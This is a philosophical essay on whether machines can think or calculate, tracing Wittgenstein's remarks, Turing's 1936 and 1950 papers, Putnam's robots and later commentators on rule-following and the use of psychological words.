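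We should also be careful with Wittgenstein's comparison between thinking and toothache, which he uses to draw attention to the word "can". In §317 of the *Investigations* he calls it a "misleading parallel" to suppose that a proposition expresses a thought as a cry expresses pain. We learn what people think largely from what they say, write and work out, and a machine might do much of this without anything resembling wincing. Penco (2024), in *Wittgenstein, Contexts, and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that "operating with signs" is not far from the 1976 hypothesis of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, that a physical system that manipulates symbols has the necessary and sufficient means for intelligence. Wittgenstein would probably not have welcomed such a general claim. Penco also quotes Wittgenstein's later remark that "thinking" is a fluid concept, and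 that we have to look separately in each case at what operating with symbols is.

### The talking pot and the wriggling fly

In the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein says more about what we do apply psychological words to. In §281 a critic suggests that on his view there is no pain without pain-behaviour. Wittgenstein answers that we can say only of a living human being, and of what resembles or behaves like one, that it has sensations, sees, is blind, hears, is deaf, is conscious or unconscious. He includes the negative words along with the positive ones. A stone doesn't see, but we don't call it blind. If the remark rules out applying these words to machines, it rules out calling them unconscious, in the sense in which a patient under anaesthetic is unconscious, as much as calling them conscious.

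The critic objects that in a fairy tale even a pot can see and hear. Wittgenstein replies in §282, "Certainly; but it can *also* talk." The storyteller has made the pot behave like a person, so we know how to go on talking about it. The critic then says that the tale is only false, not nonsensical. Wittgenstein thinks it is less simple than that and asks whether we have a clear picture of the circumstances in which we would say that a pot talked. Perhaps his readers in 1953 had none. Many people now own a smart speaker that answers questions, so they could supply the picture more easily, though they might still ask whether the speaker or a program running elsewhere was talking.

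We also say that dolls are in pain when we play with them. Wittgenstein calls this a secondary use of the concept and asks us to imagine people who ascribed pain only to inanimate things and pitied only dolls. He compares them to children in a tribe that has never seen a train, who learn from others to play at trains. They could play the game, but one might say that it didn't make the same sense to them. Similarly, our talk of a doll's pain depends on our knowing what it is to comfort a person.

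In §284 Wittgenstein asks us to look at a stone and imagine it having sensations. It seems we might as well ascribe them to a number. Then we look at a wriggling fly, and "at once these difficulties vanish". A corpse seems as inaccessible to pain as the stone. To someone who says this difference in our responses can't simply come from the way a living thing moves, he suggests that it is a transition "from quantity to quality". If the behaviour differs enough, the difference becomes one of kind, and we needn't look for a further ingredient that the fly has and the stone lacks.

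Psychological words evidently differ in how much likeness to a human being they require, and of what sort. A fly has no voice and hardly a face, yet it is enough like us for us to speak of its pain, though not for us to say that it is weighing a decision about its future. A program that writes proofs may be a better candidate than the fly for "think", but a much worse one for "pain".

### "What is like one"

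In §359 Wittgenstein asks, "Could a machine think? Could it be in pain?" He answers with another question, whether we are to call the human body such a machine, and says that it surely comes as close as possible to being one. He already had this idea in 1931. Nyiri, in *Wittgenstein and the Problem of Machine Consciousness*, quotes a manuscript from that year in which Wittgenstein says that he can imagine a machine that behaves in every detail like a human being in pain, or rather that he can call another person's body, or his own, a machine that has pains.

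Wittgenstein concedes less here than he seems to. In §286 he notices that it sounds absurd to say that a body has pain. If a man's hand hurts, we comfort the man, not the hand, and we look into his face. So even if the body is a machine, we ordinarily say that the man thinks, not that his body does.

In §360 the critic insists that a machine surely can't think. Wittgenstein denies that this is an empirical statement. He explains that we say something thinks only if it is a human being or "what is like one", but adds that we also say it of dolls, and no doubt of spirits. He then tells the reader to look at the word "to think" as a tool. Dolls and spirits are odd examples to choose if he wanted to set a strict limit. A doll looks like a human being but isn't alive and does nothing. People suppose that a spirit has intentions and can speak, but many think it has no body.

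In §361, Wittgenstein imagines a chair thinking to itself and asks where it does so. Is it in one of the chair's parts, outside its body, or nowhere? If nowhere, what is the difference between this chair's saying something to itself and the chair next to it doing so? Nobody feels a need to ask where a man talks to himself, because it is enough to say that this man is doing it. With the chair, we seem to need an answer because we want to know how the chair is supposed to be like a human being, for instance whether its head is at the top of the back.

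One could ask the same about a language model, although Wittgenstein didn't. A company may run one model on thousands of processors and in many conversations at once. If someone says that it is thinking about a problem, "it" might be the model, one conversation or the computers in a particular building. People could settle this by a convention, for example that each conversation counts separately. Until they do, we don't know how many thinkers there are supposed to be, however well the model solves the problem.

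### Did Wittgenstein rule out thinking machines?

Penco divides the commentators into antagonists, who use Wittgenstein against artificial intelligence, and compatibilists, who find support for it in his work. Some of the antagonists think he ruled out thinking machines on conceptual grounds. Nyiri quotes one of them, Stuart Shanker, as saying that the concept of consciousness "simply cannot be applied to a machine", which differs from saying that computers lack consciousness. Nyiri also quotes Anthony Kenny, who complains of the "reckless application" of words for whole human beings to things that aren't sufficiently like them. In *Men, minds and machines* (1990), P. M. S. Hacker holds that a wide range of expressions apply literally or primarily only to human beings and to creatures that behave like them. On his account, machines are bodies but don't *have* bodies. Presumably he means that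 a lathe is a solid object but has no body that it could wash, injure or be ashamed of.

The Blue Book's "logical" impossibility and the word "living" in §281 support these readings. *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (2010) argues that only living creatures, and not sophisticated robots, can literally have psychological states, because a creature's biological nature matters to the psychological significance of what it does. The fly and the corpse in §284 fit this well. Being alive also seems to matter when Wittgenstein says that our attitude to what is alive is not our attitude to what is dead. But in §281 he puts "behaves like" in brackets after "resembles", and in §283 he says simply that only of what behaves like a human being can one say that it has pains.

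The philosopher Gerard Casey found a gap in the argument that antagonists attribute to Wittgenstein. Penco sets it out as follows.

1. We are entitled to say only of human beings, and of what is sufficiently like them, that they think.
2. Machines are not sufficiently like human beings.
3. So we can't say of machines that they think.

Casey accepts that this is the argument. But to show that machines could never think, the second premise would have to be that they can never be sufficiently like human beings, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that in advance. If the premise is about the machines we have so far, it is an empirical claim, open to debate, and "sufficiently like" is vague.

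Shanker in particular faces another difficulty. Wittgenstein had no objection to calling painless decay "toothache", as long as people remembered what they had agreed to mean by it. So he can't have held the general view that a word cannot be applied outside its ordinary range. Shanker might answer that "thinks", said of a machine, would then express a different concept. Perhaps it would, but Wittgenstein also said that we can often choose whether to count two uses of a word or one, and we would still have to say what the difference was.

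Weiberg (2024), reviewing Jasmin Trächtler's German book on Wittgenstein and other minds, *Wittgensteins Grammatik des Fremdseelischen*, reports a more cautious position. For Trächtler, a thing must be like a human being for psychological words to be applied to it, but this isn't sufficient, because their application also depends on what is important to the speakers. Machines also cause a "conceptual unease". We associate the word "machine" so closely with having no soul that "a thinking machine" sounds like a contradiction, and we call someone a machine when he does things without thinking about them. This association is a simple explanation of why the sentence seemed "somehow nonsensical" in 1933. If the unease comes from this association, however, we might get rid of much of it by using a different word, and it wouldn't be a reason for denying that the thing thinks.

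Among the compatibilists, Nyiri makes most of the remark that "to think" is a tool, because people can put tools to new uses. If computers one day do things that would require intelligence in people, and our attitudes and behaviour towards them change too, he would expect the meaning of some psychological words to shift. He thought this had already begun with chess. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had pointed out that a person playing against a good chess program can't predict its moves from its design or its circuits. The player's best hope is to work out the most reasonable move, given the aim of winning, as with a human opponent. Dennett called the program's information its "beliefs" and its goals its "desires", and said that this decision was pragmatic and not intrinsically right or wrong.

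Shanker worried that if we begin to describe mechanical operations as thinking, we may start to compare people to machines and come to deny that human beings have autonomy and consciousness. Nyiri replies by citing Sherry Turkle, who studied children growing up with computers in the early 1980s. Small children sometimes took the machines to be "sort of" alive. Older ones drew finer distinctions, saying for example that computers think but don't feel. This is some evidence that people can apply one psychological word to machines without applying all the others. It doesn't show whether the children thought any less of human thinking as a result, which is what Shanker feared.

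*Between Wittgenstein and Turing* (2025) interprets Wittgenstein as concluding that machines couldn't think, and the computing pioneer Alan Turing as concluding that they could. It still finds that they seem to agree on how we should attribute thinking, and it looks for a view between theirs. It considers robots designed according to enactivism, which holds that cognition does not consist primarily in processing representations inside the head. Considering such robots makes good sense if the likeness to human beings that matters is in how something behaves in the world.

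In *Wittgenstein and Turing on AI* (2025), the philosopher Diane Proudfoot rejects the usual account that both men were behaviourists. She also rejects the other usual account, common among Wittgenstein's admirers, that he wasn't a behaviourist but was opposed to Turing and hostile to artificial intelligence. To the complaint that nobody could have had views on artificial intelligence in Wittgenstein's lifetime, she answers that he was talking about machines in the 1930s and that the British public was already discussing machine intelligence in the 1940s.

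The texts support the compatibilists a little better, though, as Nyiri himself admits, they don't predict that the word would change. In §360 Wittgenstein describes what people say but gives no reason why they could never say anything else, and his examples of dolls and spirits suggest that he wasn't looking for one. Penco thinks that Wittgenstein first treated talk of thinking machines as a category mistake and later became more ambivalent. But Wittgenstein goes on in the Blue Book to blame a misleading analogy, so he may have been less sure at first than Penco supposes.

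This still leaves open how much likeness is enough. Prospect's *Philosophy in the age of AI* (2026) notes that much in §281 depends on the word "resembles", and imagines Turing and Wittgenstein arguing about whether a single limited test could establish a resemblance, or whether one would have to look at many different contexts, including the chatbot's history and relationships.

### Electronic brains and Turing's prediction

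In October 1946 Admiral Mountbatten told the British Institution of Radio Engineers that it was now possible to make "an electronic brain", and newspapers around the world reported it. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, describes the reaction. Some people feared that "an aristocracy of super-minds" would reduce everyone else to pushing buttons. A week later the computing pioneer Douglas Hartree wrote to *The Times* that the term was misleading because it implied capabilities that the machine didn't have. He later explained that it would make the layman believe such equipment could "think for itself".

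Hartree could point to people who had apparently drawn the wrong conclusions, which critics of psychological words often can't do. His complaint was that the public had false beliefs about what the machine could do, and a more capable machine might have made those beliefs true. Wittgenstein was concerned instead with people who could be right about everything the machine did and still be confused by the word.

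*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with the question "Can machines think?" Turing says it would be dangerous to look for the answer in the normal use of the words, because that would seem to lead to a statistical survey such as a Gallup poll, which he finds absurd. He replaces this question with whether a digital computer could do well in a game where an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human being and a computer and tries to tell which is which.

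Turing's remark about polls does not seem to count against Wittgenstein's view that we have to look at how people use a word. Wittgenstein looks at what people do with the word "think" when nothing puzzles them, for example when a teacher tells a child to stop and think. A poll would record what they answer when asked whether machines can think, and that question may puzzle them as much as it puzzles any philosopher.

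Later in the paper, Turing says he believes the original question, "Can machines think?", is too meaningless to deserve discussion. He nevertheless predicts that by the end of the century educated opinion and the way people use words will both have changed, and that people who say machines think will no longer expect anyone to contradict them. He doesn't say how much of the change would be in opinion and how much in the use of words. If only opinion changed, people would come to believe that machines think in the sense the word has always had, but if only the use of words changed, they might all agree that machines think without having learnt anything new about them.

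Proudfoot argues that Turing's game can't be a behaviourist test, on which anything that behaves intelligently is intelligent, though many readers take it to be one. She says the game tests whether the interrogator is fooled, and an interrogator may simply be gullible. She relies on a 1948 report in which Turing calls intelligence an "emotional concept". He says that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict what it does, we have little temptation to imagine intelligence. One person may therefore consider a machine intelligent while another, who has found out the rules of its behaviour, doesn't.

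This comes surprisingly close to Wittgenstein's remarks on the fly and the corpse, which are also about how we react. But Turing thought that such a reaction tends to disappear when we learn how the thing works, as it does with a simple chess program, and Wittgenstein gives an example where it is hard to see how it could. In §420 of the *Investigations*, which Nyiri quotes, he suggests trying to tell oneself that some children in the street are mere automata and that all their liveliness is mere automatism. He thinks the words will become quite meaningless. A physiologist who could explain every movement the children made would presumably have the same experience.

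### A decision about robots

The American philosopher Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, thought that whether a robot is conscious calls "for a decision and not for a discovery". He imagines a community of robots who speak English, carry out experiments and at first know nothing about how they are made. A robot says that something "looks red" when it is in a certain internal state. After centuries of science, the robots find out that they are in this state when flip-flop 72, a small switching circuit, is on. Their philosophers then arrive at the mind–body problem by the same arguments as we did. Some say that seeing red simply *is* having flip-flop 72 on. Others point out that a robot can know that something looks red to it without ever having heard of flip-flops.

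Putnam writes that the robots "know" things and have "sensations", using quotation marks because he doesn't think this settles whether they really know or feel anything. To find out, he considers a robot called Oscar, who is "psychologically isomorphic" to a human. Oscar's internal states are connected with each other, with what happens to him and with what he does in the same way that a correct psychological theory says ours are.

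Paul Ziff gave one argument that Oscar isn't conscious. He held that only living things are conscious, and that we find out whether something is alive by looking at its structure. If a plant in the garden turned out to contain gears and tiny furnaces, we would say "what a clever mechanism" and not "what an unusual plant". Putnam replies that we naturally judge plants by their structure because they don't do much, but if something looks and behaves like an animal, we give more weight to its behaviour and how that behaviour is organised. Suppose someone made two robots with the same psychology, one from hardware and the other from something soft like protoplasm. Ziff's argument might commit us to saying that the soft one was alive and conscious and the other was neither. Putnam can't believe that the meaning of "alive" requires this. He adds that we can imagine a robot in love, which we couldn't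 do if the idea were a contradiction like a married bachelor.

Putnam finds the arguments that Oscar *is* conscious no better. So he imagines that the robots build robots of their own, which he calls ROBOTS, and wonder whether these have "sensations". The robots know everything about how the ROBOTS work and behave, and Putnam sees no further fact for them to discover. They have to decide whether to treat the ROBOTS as fellow members of their linguistic community or as machines. Once they have accepted the ROBOTS as members, they can find out whether a particular one is conscious in the same way they find out about each other. Until then, the statement that ROBOTS are conscious is neither true nor false. Putnam thinks that we are in the same position with robots. He would prefer to count them as conscious, since discriminating by the hardness of someone's parts seems to him as silly as discriminating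 by skin colour.

Putnam's decision is much bigger than the decision to call painless decay "unconscious toothache". Smith's dentist and his neighbour can use different words for the state of his tooth and still treat him the same way. But accepting Oscar as a member of the community means believing him when he says he is in pain, and probably doing something about it. We can't retranslate that decision into words everyone already agrees on.

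The comparison with skin colour also seems to count against Putnam. People who denied that members of another race had the same feelings they did were wrong, not just making an unfortunate decision about a statement that had no truth value. The people they mistreated were in pain whatever anyone decided. Putnam could say that the ordinary criteria of pain already applied to those people but leave Oscar's case open. That may be so, but then he needs to show that the criteria leave it open, not just that the arguments he has considered on either side are bad.

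It is also doubtful whether people decide such things at all. Rogers Albritton's reply to Putnam, printed with Putnam's paper, begins with Wittgenstein's remark that his attitude towards another human being is "an attitude towards a soul", not an *opinion* that the person has one. Albritton thinks Putnam "too ready to give robots the vote". He says we might "helplessly" accept a robot that talked incessantly. Parents don't weigh the evidence and then decide to treat their baby as someone who feels things. If we come to treat machines this way, it may happen gradually and without anyone choosing it, and somebody could still ask whether we should have let it happen.

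### When a word changes its use

Before there were steamships, someone might have asked whether a ship without sails could sail. Today we say that a steamship sails at noon, so in one sense the answer turned out to be yes. But if he wanted to know whether a ship could cross the Atlantic without the help of the wind, shipbuilders answered that question, and their answer would have been the same if everyone had kept calling what their ships did "steaming". If he wanted to know whether a ship could catch the wind without sails, the new use of the word does not answer his question.

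A change in the use of "think" answers the question whether machines can think only to the extent that people made the change because of something they found out, as chemists did with "acid", and only if what they found out is what the questioner wanted to know. Otherwise the new use replaces his question with another. Turing did this openly with his game. The replacement is easier to overlook when it happens over fifty years without anyone intending it, and someone then mistakes the fact that everybody says machines think for the discovery that they do.

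Turing's prediction has partly come true. People speak of a program "thinking" without surprising anyone, for instance when a chatbot displays the word before it answers, but they can still expect to be contradicted. Prospect describes enthusiasts who hold that we will have to credit chatbots with minds of their own, and others who call the term "artificial intelligence" a misnomer for a conjuring trick.

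By December 2026, AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and programs that check proofs line by line had confirmed several of the results. AI systems also often completed programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Wittgenstein said that the trouble with the question was not the lack of a machine that could do the job. This is easier to see now that machines can do many of the jobs people had in mind, yet people still disagree about whether the machines think. Another theorem proved by a machine would probably not settle the disagreement, because neither side doubts that the proofs are correct.

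But machines have made a difference to the question of likeness. If a student proves something that mathematicians have been trying to prove for fifty years, and she didn't copy it, we don't look for more evidence that she was thinking. So by the ordinary use of the word, such a proof is a very good ground for saying that someone has thought. An opponent can reply that it is a ground only in the case of a human being, and that nobody said a pocket calculator was thinking because it got a long division right. The opponent then has to explain what about human beings makes the proof count, such as being alive or having a body, and why that should matter to the word "think" as it obviously does to "toothache".

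The doll is also no longer much use as a model of how we talk about machines. A child who says her doll is thinking is playing and doesn't rely on the doll to come up with anything, but a mathematician who says a program thought of an approach nobody had tried is serious and goes on to use the approach. She would say much the same of a colleague. If the word misleads her, it will be because she also expects other things of the program that she would expect of the colleague. She might expect, for example, that it had been worrying about the problem for weeks, or would be pleased to hear that the approach had worked.

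## Calculate, and the human beings Turing's machines were modelled on

People who argue about whether machines think rarely argue about whether they calculate. Nobody is surprised to hear that a shop till has calculated the change. We can easily retranslate the sentence as "someone pressed the keys and the till displayed the right amount." People also accepted the word readily because of the kind of work it described before electronic machines did that work.

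### When computers were people

In the 1930s a computer was a person who calculated for a living. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), many thousands of them worked in business, government and research, using pencil and paper to follow set methods that required no insight or ingenuity. When Alan Turing was designing an early electronic machine in 1947, he said it would do the work of about 10,000 human computers, and that human computers would still have jobs doing small calculations.

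The word "computer" has changed so much that it can mislead people who read Turing's early work. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936), the computer is a human clerk, and what the clerk does at any moment depends on the symbols he is observing and on his "state of mind". A reader who knows only the present use of the word might think that Turing credits a machine with a mind.

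Turing wanted to know which numbers anyone could work out, digit by digit, by following a fixed rule, so he asked what a person does when calculating. He imagined a clerk's paper divided into squares like a child's arithmetic book, and then reduced it to a single strip. A person can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance. For example, we have to compare 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 figure by figure to tell whether they are the same number. Turing also assumed that only a finite number of states of mind matter, since with infinitely many, some would be too alike to distinguish. He could then break the work into very small steps. At each step the clerk changes one symbol or looks at a nearby square, and his state of mind may change as well.

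Turing also gave a version that doesn't mention states of mind. In it, the clerk does only one step at a sitting, then goes away and forgets it, so he has to leave himself a note with instructions for carrying out the next step and writing the next note. Turing calls this note the "counterpart" of the state of mind. For the purposes of calculation, he could therefore replace the state of mind with the note.

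### A machine that prints 0 and 1

What we now call a Turing machine does the work of this clerk. It has a tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or bears a symbol, and it scans one square at a time. It can be in any of a finite number of conditions. A table lays down what it does in each condition when it scans a given symbol: whether it prints or erases something, whether it moves left or right, and which condition it goes into next. One of Turing's first examples needs only one condition and three instructions:

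- If the square is blank, print 0.
- If the square bears a 0, move two squares to the right and print 1.
- If the square bears a 1, move two squares to the right and print 0.

On a blank tape the machine prints 0. It is now scanning a 0, so it moves two squares to the right and prints 1, then moves two more and prints 0, and so on without end. The squares in between stay blank, and in longer calculations Turing uses them for rough notes. He also gives a version with four conditions that follow a fixed order. That machine doesn't have to respond to the symbols, because its current condition determines its next step.

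Turing was careful with some psychological words. He put quotation marks around "seen" and "directly aware" when he applied them to the machine, but used none when he wrote that it can "effectively remember" earlier symbols.

Turing then described a universal machine. If its tape contains the table of any other Turing machine, written in code, the universal machine prints what that machine would have printed. Programmable computers work on the same principle. Turing argued that his machines could calculate whatever a person could calculate by following a fixed rule. The American logician Alonzo Church had independently made an equivalent proposal, so people call this claim the Church–Turing thesis.

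### Wittgenstein and Turing in Cambridge

In a letter of 11 February 1937, Turing told his mother who had already been sent the paper. Wittgenstein was second on the list of people outside Turing's own college, according to Floyd's *Chains of Life* (2016). Shanker's *Wittgenstein's Remarks on the Foundations of AI* (1998) reports that an offprint later turned up among Wittgenstein's papers. In the summer of 1937 Alister Watson, a mutual friend who had introduced the two men, arranged a discussion group in Cambridge, according to Floyd's *Turing and Wittgenstein* (2012).

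In 1939 Turing regularly attended Wittgenstein's lectures on the foundations of mathematics. Lupacchini (2026), in *Wittgenstein, Turing, and the Intelligence of Games*, describes an exchange there about giving words new uses. With ruler and compass one can construct a regular pentagon, but not a regular heptagon, and Wittgenstein asked what an "analogous" construction would be. He thought the mathematician who worked out how to construct a regular seventeen-sided figure had discovered a new kind of analogy, and so given "analogous" a new meaning that people with a certain training would find useful. Turing answered that we all know what "analogous" means. He said he understood Wittgenstein but didn't agree that it was "simply a question of giving new meanings to words".

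Wittgenstein apparently never read Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think. When his friend Norman Malcolm wrote to him about it, he replied that he hadn't read it but that it was probably not a joke. His remarks about Turing therefore concern Turing's 1936 paper and their conversations, not the imitation game.

### "Humans who calculate"

In July 1947 Wittgenstein wrote: "Turing's 'Machines'. These machines are *humans* who calculate" (*Remarks on the Philosophy of Psychology* I, §1096). The remark, which Shanker calls mystifying, makes more sense given that Turing introduced his machine by comparing it to a man computing a number. His table is a list of instructions, such as the three above, that anyone with a pencil can carry out. Turing made much the same point in 1948, when he wrote that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, "subject to strict discipline", is in effect a universal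 machine.

Wittgenstein is pointing out that Turing modelled his machines on human beings who calculate. He need not mean that people are machines, or that machines should count as people. Turing designed the machine to match a person who was only following instructions, so a computer's close resemblance to a person calculating is no evidence that people resemble machines when they are doing something else.

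Wittgenstein adds that one could also express what Turing says as games. In the interesting ones, a player who follows the rules would reach a nonsensical instruction. He mentions a "racing game" in which a player is told "Go on in the same way" when this makes no sense, say because he has got into a circle. We might imagine a board with instructions on its squares. A player who lands on square 4 reads "Do what is written on square 9", and there he finds "Move on three". Another player lands on square 12 and reads "Do what is written on square 12". This gives him nothing to do, although he hasn't lost and no rule forbids him to move. Because the instruction looks just like the one on square 4, people may not notice the problem until someone lands there.

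In the next remark Wittgenstein applies this to decimals. Suppose we have a numbered list of rules, each for writing out an endless decimal. We make up a new rule, which is to write the first digit that rule 1 gives, then the second digit that rule 2 gives, and so on. Suppose this new rule were already on the list, as number 100. We would know how to write the first ninety-nine digits, but for the hundredth we would have to write whatever we write for the hundredth. "Do the same as…" has turned into "Do the same as you are doing", so at this point the rule is not a rule, and it can't be one of those on the list.

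Floyd thinks Wittgenstein is alluding to a proof in Turing's paper. Turing supposes that a machine can determine, from the description of any other machine, whether that machine would go on printing digits for ever. He then uses it to build a second machine, which goes through the descriptions one by one. Whenever it finds a machine that would go on for ever, it computes and prints one of that machine's digits, taking the first digit from the first such machine, the second from the second, and so on.

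Since the second machine finishes with each description in a finite time, it should go on for ever too. But eventually it reaches its own description. To find the next digit to print, it would first have to work out that same digit, so it never prints it. This contradicts the supposition, so no machine can do what the first one was supposed to do. Turing used this result to prove that no general method can decide which formulas of a standard system of logic are provable. Finding such a method was the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, in his title. He knew of a shorter proof, but feared it would leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong".

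### Does a calculating machine calculate?

Wittgenstein asks whether a calculating machine calculates in the *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, which his editors compiled from his manuscripts (Part IV of the older editions, Part V of the revised one). He imagines that a calculating machine has come into existence by accident, and that someone accidentally presses its keys, or an animal walks over them, and it works out 25 × 20. Without answering yes or no, he says it is essential to mathematics that its signs are also used "in mufti", or civilian clothes. People use numerals outside mathematics to count chairs and pay bills, and he thinks this use makes a game with signs into mathematics.

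The story contains two accidents, and the machine's chance origin matters more than the chance pressing of its keys. Suppose a cat walks over the calculator on an accountant's desk, pressing the keys for 25 × 20, and "500" appears. Most of us would still say that the calculator had multiplied 25 by 20, though nobody wanted the answer, because we use such machines for multiplying every day. But suppose a machine just like it had formed by chance on an island where nobody had ever counted anything. The marks on its display would stand for nothing, like twigs blown into the shape of "500". If sailors landed there and used the machine to share out their stores, we could reasonably call it a calculating machine from then on, although nothing inside it had changed.

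Wittgenstein can't plausibly mean that every calculation needs an application of its own. Mathematicians have worked out far more digits of π than anyone will ever need, which might seem to count against him, but they write those digits in the numerals they also use for counting, and they use π itself to measure circles.

His requirement applies to human beings too. In the next remark he imagines a "human calculating machine", someone who has learnt to read through proofs in Bertrand Russell's logic, nodding at each correct step and shaking his head at a mistake, but who understands nothing else. Turing's clerks, by contrast, could also use numbers in everyday life, for example to count their wages. Turing wrote that they worked to fixed rules "without understanding", but he presumably meant without understanding the problem they were helping to solve.

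In the 1950 paper Turing came close to Wittgenstein's point. He distinguished a machine's "errors of functioning", such as electrical faults, from its "errors of conclusion", such as printing a false equation. He said errors of conclusion can arise only when some meaning is attached to the machine's output. On that view the machine on the island could break down, but it couldn't get a sum wrong until the sailors arrived and gave its output a meaning.

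### The right numeral and the rule

Suppose a worn part makes the accountant's calculator show 510 for 25 × 20. The calculator still obeys the laws of physics, so we can't tell from those laws alone that 510 is a mistake. Wittgenstein had made a similar point in the early 1930s about the pianola, a piano that plays from a roll of punched paper, in a passage Raleigh discusses in *Wittgenstein's Remarks on Technology and Mental Mechanisms*. If the meaning of the holes were simply their effect on the mechanism, it would include the hisses and bangs of a pianola in bad condition. Anyone who counts only their effect on a pianola in good condition is already relying on an idea of what it ought to play.

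In the 1939 lectures Turing suggested that a multiplication could be regarded as an experiment. He compared telling a man to put weights in a pan and see which way the lever swings with telling him to look up figures in a table and see what the result is. In both cases, Turing said, one wants to see what will happen in the end. Wittgenstein replied that being interested in the result doesn't make something an experiment. In an experiment we have to accept whatever happens. In a calculation we have already fixed what counts as obeying the rules, so someone who multiplies 25 by 20 and gets 510 has made a mistake and hasn't discovered anything about those numbers. Elsewhere in the *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics* he adds that calculation depends on people's agreement. If people kept getting different results and couldn't reach an understanding about them, we couldn't say that they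 were all calculating.

In *Turing, Wittgenstein and the Science of the Mind*, Proudfoot and Copeland rely on a related distinction between acting in accordance with a rule and following it. They are replying to the philosopher Justin Leiber, who thought that Wittgenstein had anticipated the view that the mind works like a computer. Leiber's example was a grocer who fetches five red apples in steps that a computer could apparently carry out. Proudfoot and Copeland answer that two people could go through the same steps while only one of them was following the rules and understood the request. On their reading of Wittgenstein, someone who follows a rule has been trained to do so, lives among people who have the custom of following it, and judges whether she and others have followed it correctly. They add that we can calculate a planet's path, but nobody supposes that the planet runs through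 a procedure to work out where to go next.

A calculator is unlike the planet, because people build it to give the answers their rules require. But it doesn't meet these conditions for following the rules itself. If a child writes that 25 × 20 is 50, we can show her what went wrong, and she may say she left off a nought and then look for the same slip in her other sums. If a calculator shows the wrong answer, we repair it or throw it away. A program that tests its own answer and rewrites it when the test fails is harder to classify. It responds to correction in a way the calculator doesn't, though it has not obviously grown up in a custom or come to care whether the answer is right.

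*Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* argues from ordinary usage that Cal, a pocket calculator, thinks, because Cal calculates and calculating is a paradigm case of thinking. To the objection that Cal doesn't *really* calculate, the paper replies that any standard that rules out Cal will either rule out human beings too or be one that people can check only in themselves.

Wittgenstein's distinctions suggest a standard that avoids both difficulties, which is whether someone uses numbers to count things and accepts correction. We can observe this, and most people do both. The first premise is also less obvious than it looks. The clerks' methods required no insight, and an experienced clerk could probably add up a column while thinking about something else. If we readily apply "calculate" to machines because calculating demands so little, we can't infer much about thinking from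 our use of the word. Still, it would be unfair to say that the word misled the argument's defender, since he considers the proposed differences and argues that they don't matter.

### The machine that never breaks

In §193 of the *Investigations* Wittgenstein says that if we know a machine, its future movements seem to be in it from the start, already completely determined. We talk as if the parts could move only in this way, and forget that they might bend, break off or melt. He explains that we often use a machine, or a picture of one, as a symbol for a particular way of moving. We might show someone a drawing of a wheel with ten teeth driving a wheel with twenty, and expect him to work out that the second turns half as fast. No tooth can snap off in the drawing, because we are using the drawing as a rule for working out the movement. To predict what a real gearbox will do, we also need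 to know about the steel and the oil.

In §194 Wittgenstein says that people come to think, when doing philosophy, that a machine's possible movements are already in it in some mysterious way. They say that the machine *has* certain possibilities of movement, and then imagine a possibility as a sort of shadow of the movement. He thinks the puzzle goes away when we ask how we use the phrase "possibility of movement" about a particular machine.

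Turing's machines are abstract, like a machine in a drawing. He defined an automatic machine as one whose motion is "completely determined" by its condition and the symbol it is scanning. If a real device built from his table for printing 0 and 1 alternately printed 0 1 0 0, we would say that the device had broken down, not that Turing was wrong about what his machine prints. Turing recognised this in 1950, when he called such abstract machines "mathematical fictions" that by definition can't suffer errors of functioning, and said that in this sense it is true that "machines can never make mistakes". Applying that statement to a real machine would be the error Wittgenstein describes.

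The symbol can also mislead us about people. Anything that is really in a person's head when she grasps a rule can fail, as gears can, and we would still need the rule to judge which of its products were failures. We can miss this if we picture her grasp of the rule as an ideal machine in her head, because then all her future answers seem to be stored in it and she seems unable to go wrong.

### From mechanical rules to mechanical minds

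In *Wittgenstein versus Turing on the Nature of Church's Thesis*, Shanker (1987) says he believes Turing moved from the claim that a machine can carry out certain rules to the claim that the mind is mechanical, and thought the second claim followed from his work of 1936. Shanker reads Wittgenstein as opposing this step, and takes Wittgenstein's phrase "humans who calculate" as an objection to it. On this reading, a person may follow a rule mechanically, without stopping to think, but she is still following a rule, which is not the same as being a mechanism.

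Proudfoot and Copeland deny that Turing made any such inference. The Church–Turing thesis concerns what can be worked out by a step-by-step procedure that needs no insight. To conclude that a Turing machine could reproduce everything a mind does, one must also assume that everything a mind does can be worked out in this way, which might be false. They think Turing was particularly unlikely to overlook this, because his own paper proves that no Turing machine can print certain sequences of digits. Turing did say in 1947 and 1948 that the brain was probably a kind of computing machine, but they regard this as a conjecture about the brain, not a consequence of his mathematics.

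Turing's text supports them. He wrote of the states of mind that "need be taken into account" in computing a number, and didn't claim that a person has no others. The logician Kurt Gödel nevertheless accused him of making a philosophical error by ignoring that the mind constantly develops as people use it. Lupacchini defends Turing by arguing that he was identifying what goes into a calculation. The distinction Shanker finds in Wittgenstein is still a good one, and it counts against anyone who makes the inference, even if Turing didn't.

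Floyd (2019), in *Teaching and Learning with Wittgenstein and Turing*, argues that the two men's ideas were allied. She thinks the tables of instructions in the *Brown Book* probably inspired Turing's tables, and that Wittgenstein first drafted §§193–194 in response to Turing's paper, after the discussions of 1937. On her reading, Wittgenstein there credits Turing with showing that formal logic rests on steps ordinary people can take, and warns others not to misuse the idea. Ray Monk, Wittgenstein's biographer, is not convinced by her arguments and sees the two as opponents.

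The dates fit Floyd's account but don't prove it. Wittgenstein doesn't mention Turing in §§193–194. He had trained as an engineer, was writing about pianolas years before he could have read Turing's paper, and had already described people trained to read aloud like machines. But Floyd is probably right that Wittgenstein wasn't attacking the paper. "Humans who calculate" accurately describes what Turing had analysed, and Wittgenstein doesn't dispute Turing's proof in his remarks about the game.

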